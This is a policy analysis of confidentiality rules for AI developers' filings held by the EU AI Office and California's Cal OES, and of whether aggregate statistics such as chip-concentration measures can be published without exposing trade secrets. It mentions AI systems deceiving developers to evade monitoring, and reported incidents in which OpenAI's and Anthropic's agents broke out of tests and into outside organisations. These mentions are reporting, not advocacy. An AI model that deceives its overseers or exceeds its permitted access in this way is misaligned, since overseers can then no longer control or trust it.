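# Confidentiality of AI filings held by regulators, and the publication of aggregate statistics from them

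## Background: secret filings and public totals

The European Union and California require developers of the most capable AI models to give regulators information that the public does not see. A filing is any document or data that a developer gives a regulator because a law requires it or the regulator asks for it.

Few companies build models of this kind. Suppose a regulator asks five of them how many AI chips each one uses. Researchers and legislators would like to know how concentrated the field is, such as whether one developer runs half of all the chips or the five run about the same number. The regulator could easily calculate this, but each company's number may be a trade secret, and readers can often work out one company's number from a statistic that covers so few. Statistical offices have the same problem with business surveys. They handle it with statistical disclosure control,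 a set of methods for publishing figures so that nobody can learn, or closely estimate, what any one respondent reported.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It can request information, evaluate models and impose sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a confidential portal for AI developers. Developers use it to report critical safety incidents and send periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

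Both arrangements are new. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall only on those with annual revenues above $500 million. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, which is sensible, but the resulting short list of respondents is a poor basis for publishing statistics.

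### The case for secrecy and the case for figures

Competition is the most familiar reason for filing in confidence. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) describe secrecy as one way companies earn a return on research, alongside patents and copyright. They apply this to customer lists, business plans and market research as well as technology. A rival that knew how many chips an AI developer had, and how it split them between training new models and serving customers, could make a fair guess at when the developer's next model would arrive.

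Security is a separate reason to keep filings confidential. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An account of how the model did this would help the regulator, but also anyone who wanted to repeat it. The security argument is strong for descriptions of incidents and defences, weaker for a count of chips or users, and weaker still for a total across several companies.

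Confidentiality also encourages candour. *Magnitude tabular data*, a methods chapter for statistical offices, describes how a company may react when it realises that a competitor can work out its turnover from a published table. It may refuse to answer the next survey or, if the survey is compulsory, send in inaccurate numbers. British official guidance, the Statistical Disclosure Control Expert Group's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), likewise notes that without respondents there are no statistics. AI developers have less room to misreport than this suggests, since SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and the AI Office can impose sanctions. But under SB 53 developers write their own summaries, which can be true and still contain little information. A regulator that depends on companies volunteering more than the minimum therefore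 has good reason to protect their confidence.

None of this is a reason to keep information from the regulator. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the lawyer Ian Gauci criticizes the AI Act for not distinguishing public disclosure, which exposes a company to copying and competitive harm, from confidential disclosure to an authority that must keep the material secret. Published statistics fall between the two, because the regulator sees the full filings and the public sees only figures computed from them. The dispute is over how much those figures reveal about the filings.

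The people who want such numbers also have good reasons. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and companies are not supplying much of it on their own. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found an average of about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, which had new indicators and new companies in 2025, but some of it is real. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were most opaque about training data, training compute, and the usage and impact of their models. Compute and usage are the most natural measures of concentration.

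Outsiders therefore have to estimate AI developers' compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five leading developers, using companies' power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' figures and Epoch's own study of data centres. It puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million. DeepMind's 90% range runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the best public estimate cannot establish which company had the most. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its capacity over time.

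Some writers want figures that give early warning when power is becoming concentrated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a company or country at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, and that in the extreme a single country, company or person could end up with almost all global power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that outsiders might not see this build-up if a company used its own AI systems to speed up its research. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require reports of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

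These arguments support filing more strongly than publication. *The Closing Window* asks that governments know, which they can do without telling anyone. The case for public statistics also requires the claim, which seems right, that governments may be slow to act on what they hold, or that citizens should be able to check whether they have acted. The scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* also makes it harder to rely on chip counts, because the worry there is that capabilities advance without a visible build-up of hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, since one would still have to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Spreading capabilities widely also brings problems, such as whether anyone can monitor them. A public concentration figure would be a fairly crude input to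 judgements about power, but it would still improve on a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for a single company.

### What the law means by a trade secret

The European Union's directive sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, either as a whole or in the precise arrangement of its parts. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

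California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defines a trade secret in nearly the same way but with two requirements. The information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it. Its holder must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The statute's examples, such as a formula, a program or a method, sound more like know-how than data, but the list is not exhaustive and includes compilations.

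A developer that has kept its chip count secret could probably meet either test, but OpenAI could not claim secrecy for the power capacity it has already disclosed. One company's answer to a question can therefore be a trade secret even if another company has already made its own answer public.

On a plain reading, a combined figure for five companies is nobody's trade secret, because no single developer ever held it or took steps to keep it secret. The objection to publishing it must therefore be that a reader could work out one company's figure from it. The directive also doesn't decide what a regulator may publish. Its recitals preserve both the rules that allow public authorities to disclose business information they hold and the confidentiality duties that bind them. For the AI Office, those duties come mainly from Article 78 of the AI Act. For Cal OES, they come from SB 53, which also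 exempts the filings from the state's public-records law.

### From microdata to a measure of concentration

Microdata are records about individual people or companies. An aggregate statistic is a figure computed from several respondents' records, such as a total or an average. In the invented example below, the six developers' chip counts are microdata, and the total at the bottom is an aggregate statistic.

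| Developer | Chips (thousands) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 1,600 |
| B | 250 | 25 | 625 |
| C | 150 | 15 | 225 |
| D | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| E | 60 | 6 | 36 |
| F | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 2,602 |

Measures of concentration are aggregates too. A concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few companies, such as the top three (CR3) or top four (CR4). Here CR3 is 40 + 25 + 15 = 80%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all the companies, here 2,602, or 0.2602 if shares are written as fractions instead of percentages. It approaches zero when many tiny companies divide a market, and reaches 10,000 (or 1) when one company has the whole market.

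Squaring gives extra weight to the largest shares, so the HHI distinguishes cases that have the same concentration ratio. If the six shares were 60, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5, CR3 would still be 80%, but the HHI would rise to 3,950.

Concentration ratios for AI already exist, based on outside estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This five-company ratio measures ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, so a ratio based on use would cover different companies and might be quite different.

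### Three kinds of disclosure

The Statistical Disclosure Control Expert Group says a disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about another person or organisation from released data. This can happen to a company in three ways, which call for different defences.

One risk is that a reader works out who the respondent is. Removing names from a table is the obvious defence, and it may help in a survey of thousands of shops. It does almost nothing to protect AI developers, since anyone who follows the industry can list the companies that train the largest models. Identification usually matters because a reader who recognises the company can then learn a fact about it.

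A published total can also reveal a company's exact value. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a region with a single mining company. If a table shows "turnover of mining companies in region X" and a nearby competitor knows there is only one, the competitor learns that company's exact turnover.

The remaining kind of disclosure is a close estimate. In the chapter's example, the region now has 51 mining companies, but one of them accounts for 99% of the turnover. Nobody can compute that company's turnover exactly, but the published total overstates it by only about 1%, so the other 50 companies give it almost no protection. This kind of disclosure is the most worrying for AI, where a few companies are very large and their identities are well known.

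### Why adding figures together does not protect anyone

A published total can reveal a company's figure to its competitor, the reader for whom it has the most commercial value, even if the general public can't work it out. Suppose developer A has 700,000 chips, developer B has 300,000, and a regulator publishes only the total, one million. A member of the public who knows nothing else learns only that neither company has more than a million. But A can subtract its own 700,000 from the total to get B's exact number, and B can do the same to A. Publishing the average instead changes nothing, since anyone can double 500,000 to recover the total.

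Suppose a third developer, C, joins with 10,000 chips, bringing the total to 1,010,000. A can subtract its own figure and learn that B has at most 310,000 chips, which is about 3% above the true number. B can do the same and get 710,000 for A, which is 1.4% too high. Adding a small company prevents exact disclosure, but the remaining estimates would be about as useful to most businesses as the exact figures. Statistical offices address this with dominance rules, which withhold a total when the largest respondents make up too much of it.

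More respondents of similar size would partly help. With four companies in the total, any one of them can recover only the sum of the other three. But *Magnitude tabular data* notes that three of the four could pool their figures to work out the fourth company's, and that a financial adviser who worked for three of them could do this alone. Cloud companies that rent chips to several AI developers may be in a similar position.

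Readers who are neither competitors nor advisers can also use a published statistic to estimate a company's secret figure. They can combine the statistic with outside information, meaning whatever they already know, even if it is only approximate. For example, Epoch AI's 90% range for SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, while its range for DeepMind spans about 1.5 million. If a regulator published an exact total for those two companies, anyone could subtract the two ends of SpaceXAI's range from it to get a range for DeepMind only 149,000 wide, about a tenth as wide as Epoch AI's.

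## Confidentiality of documentation held by the EU AI Office

Much of what the AI Office can learn about a developer starts in the developer's own files. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that put such models on the EU market, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to assess and reduce risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Providers must send incident reports to the Office without being asked, but they hand over the technical documentation only when the Office requests it.

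More than 25 companies, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice with more detailed terms, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Under the Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep old versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. A standard form marks which items are for the Office, for national authorities or for companies that build products on the model.

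### How the Office asks for a document

Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, ask a provider for this documentation and for any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. Under the Code, the Office will ask only for items on the form that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. The Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

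Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to whatever the Office obtains under Articles 53 and 55, including trade secrets. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the result as a system of tiers. Regulators can see the most, through a confidential channel. Companies that build on a model get what they need to use it lawfully, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The public tier does not include how many chips a provider has or how many people use its models.

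### The first requests

The Office's first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. She said the Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them.

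The security questions were about how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Office also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also puts the number of recipients in the dozens.

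"More than 30 companies" is a very simple aggregate statistic, but an outsider could still guess a good part of the list of companies. Virkkunen explained that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries, and anyone can check which developers have published a summary.

In October, Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations. The Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. These may be the August requests or later ones, but Virkkunen's description of their subjects (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) fits what she had said in August.

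The questions and answers remain secret. In September the Commission would not even say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these accounts mentions a question about chips, users or revenue, so there is no sign yet that the Office has collected the figures needed to measure concentration.

It is also a little unclear how binding a "simple request" is. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law available on EUR-Lex, a company may decline a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, but any answer it gives must be correct. A request by formal decision obliges the company to reply. Euractiv describes a similar escalation for model providers. They have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission would send another request before fining them for not replying.

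### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2025, though online copies of the Act give different dates. The header of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives 2 August 2026, which is the general starting date for the Act. But Article 113 makes an exception, and the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2025 for Article 78, as does the European Audiovisual Observatory. The earlier date matters because providers were already dealing with the Office informally during the year between the two dates, and Article 78 protected whatever they handed over before the Office could compel anybody to answer.

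The first paragraph binds the Commission, the national authorities that police AI products, the bodies that certify them, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in a way that protects, "in particular", the following interests:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
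- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Protection for trade secrets does not extend to the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest or protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises. The other items on the list concern the state more than companies, so a statistic could be harmless to every developer and still conflict with them. If the Office announced that two of six developers had failed a security check, it might not expose a trade secret, but it could alert the two companies to an investigation or encourage attackers to look for them.

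Under the second paragraph, the authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and for exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A statistical office, by contrast, collects data to publish figures and usually wants to keep old returns so that it can revise those figures.

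The remaining paragraphs deal with sharing information. Paragraph 3 requires national authorities and the Commission, in certain cases involving police, border or asylum authorities, to consult the authority that supplied information in confidence before disclosing it. These cases have little to do with a developer's chip count. Paragraph 4 leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, and it preserves duties to give information under criminal law.

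Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in other countries that have signed adequate confidentiality agreements. The Office and Cal OES would presumably need an agreement of this kind to combine their filings into a figure that covers both sides of the Atlantic. It isn't clear whether an agency of a single American state would count among the "regulatory authorities of third countries" to which the paragraph applies.

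### When a case may end in a fine

A filing can be disclosed more widely if the Commission opens proceedings against a provider. A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from its competitors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, contains the rules for this. Most of it concerns model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine, but its Articles 8 and 9, on access to the file and confidential information, apply only to the fining proceedings. An ordinary answer to an information request stays under Article 78 unless it enters the file of such a case.

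Suppose the Commission accuses developer A of poor security and relies partly on documents from developer B. Once the Commission has sent A its preliminary findings, A can ask for access to the file. A itself receives every document mentioned in the findings, with B's business secrets redacted. A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted.

The Commission sets conditions for these outsiders. A must name them to the Commission in advance, and they can't be A's employees. They may show the documents only to people who have signed the same terms, which keeps the documents from A's managers. Any of them who takes a job with A or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years after it, must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. The Commission can also require them to read some documents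 on its premises. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to B outweighs A's need to see it.

If A's lawyers think that A itself needs to read one of B's documents, they have one week from getting access to ask for a non-confidential version that they can pass on to A. If B won't agree, the Commission decides.

These provisions also create a problem for statistics. An economist who has read B's chip count for a case still knows it when the Office publishes an industry total. Using that count to work out another developer's figure would break the terms of disclosure but be very hard to detect. When a regulator calculates how much a reader could learn from a total, it should probably account for readers like this economist.

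Article 9 requires the Commission to tell B that others may get access to its documents. The Commission can require B to mark its secrets, justify each confidentiality claim, supply a version without the secrets, and briefly describe everything it has removed. If B doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

The Commission can also reject B's claims, either because the information is not secret or because there is an "overriding interest" in disclosing it. It then notifies B, which has one week to object. If B objects, the Commission can still issue a reasoned decision to disclose the information, setting a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies B of the decision.

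The regulation does not define an overriding interest. According to its recitals, the Commission should weigh the harm of disclosure against a company's right to defend itself, so the clause most naturally covers disclosure for that purpose. It is hard to read as a general power to publish secret market data because the public would find them useful.

### What the industry objected to

The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued in April that the draft of this regulation gave third parties overly broad access to sensitive files and left the Commission too much discretion over redactions (CCIA Europe, 2026). The table compares the group's main requests on confidentiality, and one on deadlines, with the final text.

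| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the file | Access only for people with a need to know | Named outside advisers can see the unredacted file; the Commission may withhold documents in exceptional circumstances |
| Objections to disclosure | Extensions of the one-week period for large or complex files | The period is still one week |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least four weeks instead of the draft's 14 days, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
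| Records of the Commission's access to a model | No power to make providers disable and remove them | The Commission may make providers disable logging, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation require |
| Outside experts who evaluate models | A formal right to object to an expert, compulsory security checks, and deletion of data when the contract ends | Providers may submit reasoned observations; the Commission must assess security arrangements; Article 78(2), with its duty to delete, applies to experts |

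The companies gained some time and some influence over the choice of experts, but little on access to the file, which was their main concern about secrecy. A company with hundreds of disputed passages also might not be able to get more than the one week allowed for objections. Article 13 of the regulation lets the Commission extend time limits it has set itself, on a reasoned request from a provider, but the one-week limit is set by the regulation.

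CCIA Europe also worried that a single expert might evaluate several competing providers and leak one company's secrets to another. The final text requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission, but it doesn't ban the same expert from evaluating rivals. A ban might have been impractical because so few people can evaluate these models well.

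### Requests from the public

Citizens and residents of the EU can ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law. The Commission must release a document unless an exception in Article 4 applies. The most relevant exceptions protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, but neither applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission should release the rest. If it can't tell whether an exception applies to a company's document, it consults the company.

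Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, by contrast, forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, their business relations or their costs. The duty continues after they leave office, and the implementing regulation extends it to the independent experts who evaluate models.

In 2025 the Commission fully refused access to about 23% of the documents requested and gave partial access to another 49%, according to the European Commission's *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026). Commercial interests made up 14% of the exceptions it applied at this first stage. The exception for investigations rose from 8% at the first stage to 22% when applicants asked for a review. These figures cover every department of the Commission, so they are a poor guide to how it would treat files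 from AI developers.

A dispute about the social network X is more relevant. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. They send their risk reports to the Commission and must later publish them, though they may withhold some sensitive information. The Commission received X's first report in September 2023, and a journalist requested it two weeks later.

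The Commission refused to release the report in November 2023, citing X's commercial interests. The following month it opened an investigation into X. In June 2024 it confirmed its refusal, now relying on a "general presumption" that releasing the report would harm both X's commercial interests and the investigation. Such a presumption allows an institution to refuse a document because of its type, without assessing its contents.

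The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2025 she recommended that the Commission assess the report individually and release as much as possible, including passages that X had removed from its own published version. The Commission declined, arguing among other things that it would have to judge highly sensitive information if X did not reply to a consultation, and that wanting to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest.

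Anjinho closed the case in May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), she points out that under the Commission's reasoning no document by an outside author could be released, because any author might fail to reply. She also rejects the idea that public scrutiny of a large platform is a private matter. MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes that her finding does not legally bind the Commission.

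Her main argument does not apply to most AI filings. She relies heavily on the DSA's duty to publish the reports, which means platforms can't expect everything in them to stay secret. The AI Act imposes no such duty for technical documentation or answers to the Office, so a developer that fills in the form for the Office can reasonably expect much of it to remain confidential.

She also contrasts risk reports with documents for which EU courts have accepted a general presumption, and says the DSA has no privileged access rules for risk reports. The Commission, however, thinks the reports fall under the access rules for its case files. For AI developers, the new regulation sets special access rules, but only for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission would so have a better case for refusing access to an entire enforcement file than it had with X's report. The presumption seems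 harder to justify for an ordinary answer to an information request outside any proceedings.

Some of her other arguments do apply. The Commission told her that disclosure would damage its dialogue with platforms, but she thought this unlikely because platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't. AI providers are in the same position. This addresses the concern that companies will refuse to reply, but disclosure could still make their replies less candid.

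Even read generously, Regulation 1049/2001 gives access only to documents the Commission already holds. It doesn't oblige the Office to calculate a new statistic, such as a concentration measure, from several companies' answers. If the Office had already calculated one, say for an internal briefing, the Regulation would apply to the briefing as it does to any other document. To withhold the figure, the Office would need to explain how releasing it could harm a company or another protected interest.

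### Whether the Office may publish statistics

Article 78 does not expressly permit or forbid publishing statistics. A developer that wanted to stop the Office from publishing a total could argue that the article's scope is broad. It covers "information and data" that authorities obtain in their work, whether or not they are trade secrets, and the words "in particular" suggest that the list of protected interests is not exhaustive. The developer could add that paragraphs 4 and 5 allow warnings and certain exchanges between authorities but don't mention statistics, and that legislators could have included an express exception for aggregates, as EU banking law does.

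The argument for publication rests on the article's wording, which requires confidentiality "in such a manner as to protect" particular interests. If no reader can work out anything about a company from a total, it is hard to see which of the company's interests publishing that total would harm. The strict reading is also too broad, because it would prevent the Office from revealing even how many providers had answered its questions.

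Margoni and King's work gives this side some support. They argue that trade secrecy in the AI Act is a conditional limit, which a company must justify and an authority must review. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required a case-by-case assessment. But that case concerned a person's right of access under data protection law, and nobody has a comparable right to a statistic about chips. Margoni and King also apply the judgment mainly to the public summary of training content, which the Act requires providers to publish.

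Article 78 probably does not bar publishing a statistic that reveals no secret. Until a court rules on the point, though, the Office would be taking some legal risk, and it would need to be able to show that the statistic reveals no secret. That is hard to show when there are only a handful of providers. For example, Article 78 plainly bars publishing a total for only two developers if their figures are trade secrets. Legislators could remove the doubt about safe aggregates by adding an exception like the one in banking law, but they would still have to decide what counts as safe.

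The duty to request only what is strictly necessary is probably the bigger obstacle. The Office would have to connect each question to the assessment of risk and to its own powers, so it couldn't send out a questionnaire just because researchers want a concentration ratio. Some questions would be fairly easy to justify. The amount of computation used to train a model helps to determine whether the model counts as having systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to a model's reach in the EU market, which gives the Office a reason to ask about users. It would be harder to justify asking about a developer's total stock of chips, including those that serve customers or train unreleased models.

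The necessity requirement also makes complete coverage harder. A useful total needs an answer from every large developer, for the same date and with the same definitions. An enforcement authority asks the companies it has questions about, and the Office left some providers out of its August requests because it was already talking to them. It could end up, for example, with recent figures for four developers, old figures for two and none for the company with the most chips.

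Article 78 limits what data the Office can request and how long it can keep them, but has no separate rule on whether it may reuse data it already properly holds to produce a statistic. The Digital Omnibus introduced a reuse rule for AI systems that the Office supervises directly, under which it may use the information it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The Omnibus left Article 78 unchanged and added no equivalent rule for models. Even if the Office followed the same rule for models, it could argue that a statistic about concentration serves that purpose by helping to show how widely the failure of one model would spread, although this argument is stronger for statistics about users than for statistics about chips.

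The Office could calculate statistics from providers' answers before it has to delete them. Suppose it asks eight providers about training computation in March, to check how it should classify their models, and finishes the check in September. It would then have to delete the eight answers, unless it still needed them for that purpose, but it could reasonably keep a total it had already calculated, because it had not collected the total from anyone. After deleting the answers, it could no longer check the total or calculate a different measure, such as an HHI, that it had not thought of in time.

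The Office may be able to keep some answers for much longer. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A request for information about the breach restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years, with extra time while a court case is pending. This justifies keeping evidence of a possible breach, but not keeping everybody's answers in case they prove useful.

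The Code's ten-year rule also helps, because the provider still has the documentation after the Office has deleted its copy. The Office could ask for old versions again, but it would need a new reason that meets the same test of strict necessity. The rule binds only signatories and covers only the model documentation. The Code also encourages signatories to consider publishing some of that documentation, and the Office could use anything they published in a statistic without drawing on confidential filings.

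## Confidentiality of reports held by California's Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 sets out when developers must send incident reports and risk summaries to Cal OES, whereas the AI Office mostly has to request the documents it wants. The summaries cover catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a company's use of its models in its own work.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report incidents. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it. Only large frontier developers also have to send the summaries. The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes their affiliates' revenue, so a small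 laboratory inside a big corporate group qualifies.

A large developer that fails to report an incident or send a summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The penalty section doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. Any count of incidents is therefore likely to be more complete for large developers.

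### What developers have to report

An incident report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer normally has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police instead of Cal OES. Members of the public can also report incidents.

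Few events qualify. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

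A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

The Hugging Face incident shows how high SB 53's reporting threshold is. During an internal security test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold. OpenAI, a Californian company, did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI.

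Developers send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk every three months by default, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a format or require developers to send the underlying assessments. One company's summary might cover January to March and another's a single model in May, which would make them hard to combine even if they weren't confidential.

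### Who can see a filing

Most of the confidentiality rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code (reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack). Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to enforce the need-to-know limit on reports related to internal use and to protect them from unauthorised access. This duty plainly covers the risk summaries. It arguably also covers an incident report that the developer has marked as associated with internal use, but not a report about a public chatbot. The gap may matter little in practice, since Cal OES invites developers to submit both kinds of report confidentially through the same portal.

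Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

SB 53 requires the official to consider the risks of sending a report, but leaves the decision to the official. Suppose a report explains how a model got past a monitoring system whose design is a trade secret. If the official considers the risks and still believes a legislative committee needs the report, the official can send it with the design included. SB 53 doesn't require the official to redact the design, warn the developer or get a promise of confidentiality from the committee. A company whose documents are in an EU case file gets at least a week to object before the Commission discloses its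 secrets, but section 22757.13 has no equivalent.

The provision that lets Cal OES send reports onward also covers reports from employees who warn of dangers at their companies, but it does not cover the risk summaries. The better reading seems to be that Cal OES may not share the summaries, although one could argue that it may share them with any official who needs to know. The Legislature would have had little reason to authorise transfers of two kinds of report by name if Cal OES could already transfer all three.

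SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of incident reports either. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with suitable regulators abroad, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to send incident reports to the Commission. A statistic that combined both regulators' filings would probably need a change in California law or the developers' consent.

### The exemption from the Public Records Act

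The California Public Records Act gives people a right to inspect the records of state and local agencies, subject to exemptions. SB 53 exempts incident reports, risk summaries and employee reports as entire categories, so Cal OES doesn't have to show that releasing a particular report would hurt anyone. This statutory exemption is stronger than the "general presumption" against disclosure that the European Commission had to defend before the Ombudsman in the dispute over X's risk report.

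The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits public access to official records. SB 53's one-sentence justification is that publishing the filings' contents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Trade secrets are not part of that justification, although other parts of SB 53 protect them. The justification is a strong reason to withhold an account of how a model escaped its controls, but a very weak reason to withhold the number of companies that filed a report.

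An exemption removes Cal OES's duty to release the reports that people submit, but doesn't by itself forbid their release. A table that Cal OES staff compiled from those reports is a different document, and a journalist could request it. Cal OES would probably reply that the table reveals the contents of exempt reports, which would be convincing if the table covered three incidents but much less so if it covered 300.

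California's exemption doesn't apply to copies of a report held by federal agencies. Those agencies would apply the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

### The annual report

SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents (section 22757.13(g)). The reporting requirement begins on 1 January 2027.

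The annual report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed" since the previous report. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. If a developer reports an incident in December and Cal OES reviews it after finishing that year's report, the incident is counted in the next one. A rise in the count could therefore mean that more incidents happened, or only that staff had worked through a backlog.

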